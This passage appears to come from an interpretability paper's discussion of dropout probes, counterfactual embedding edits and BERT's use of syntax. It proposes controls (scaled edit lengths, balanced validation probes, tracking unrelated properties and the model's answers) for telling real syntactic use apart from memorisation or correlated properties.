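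Testing on new material provides some protection against mistaking memorisation for evidence that the model uses syntax. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes mainly on newspaper sentences and used them on invented sentences about strangers, vets and telescopes. The edits still worked, which makes simple memorisation unlikely, but a probe that had learned general rules for parsing words could also have passed this test.

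Comparing dropout probes that have no hidden layer with those that have one or two would show how much the effects depend on this freedom, and whether simple probes also benefit from dropout.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether dropout merely makes the edits longer by scaling them so that, for each sentence, the distance between the two counterfactual embeddings is the same for standard and dropout probes. In the linear example, this removes dropout's advantage when there is one copy of the parse, but not when there are two. With two copies and a distance of 2 between the counterfactual embeddings, the dropout edits change copy 1 by 1.41. The standard edits don't change copy 1, so lengthening them doesn't affect a model that uses that copy.

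Even if the edits were equal in size, a correlated property could still explain the larger effect, since more of the dropout probe's edit could go toward changing that property. Researchers would therefore need independent validation probes for both the parse and the likely alternatives, trained on separate sentences that are balanced so that noun number and word order do not predict the parse. Several validation probes that read different parts of the embedding would also help check whether the edit had changed every copy of the parse.

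The next step would be to measure how much each edit changes unrelated properties, including noun number, word identity, word order and plausibility. If dropout changed the parse more completely without changing these properties more, its larger effects would be much better evidence that the model uses syntax. If it also changed these properties more, researchers could add a penalty for such changes to the edit's loss and see how much of the effect remained.

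Recording the model's answer throughout the edit would help to detect unnatural embeddings. In the two-copy example, the dropout edit reaches (−1, −1), the natural embedding for the other parse, before it overshoots. A model that uses the parse should have changed its answer by then. If the answer changed only later, the edit might have activated a mechanism that ordinary sentences never use. For BERT, researchers could estimate the natural range of embeddings from unambiguous sentences with similar words, such as "The girl who had the telescope saw the boy".
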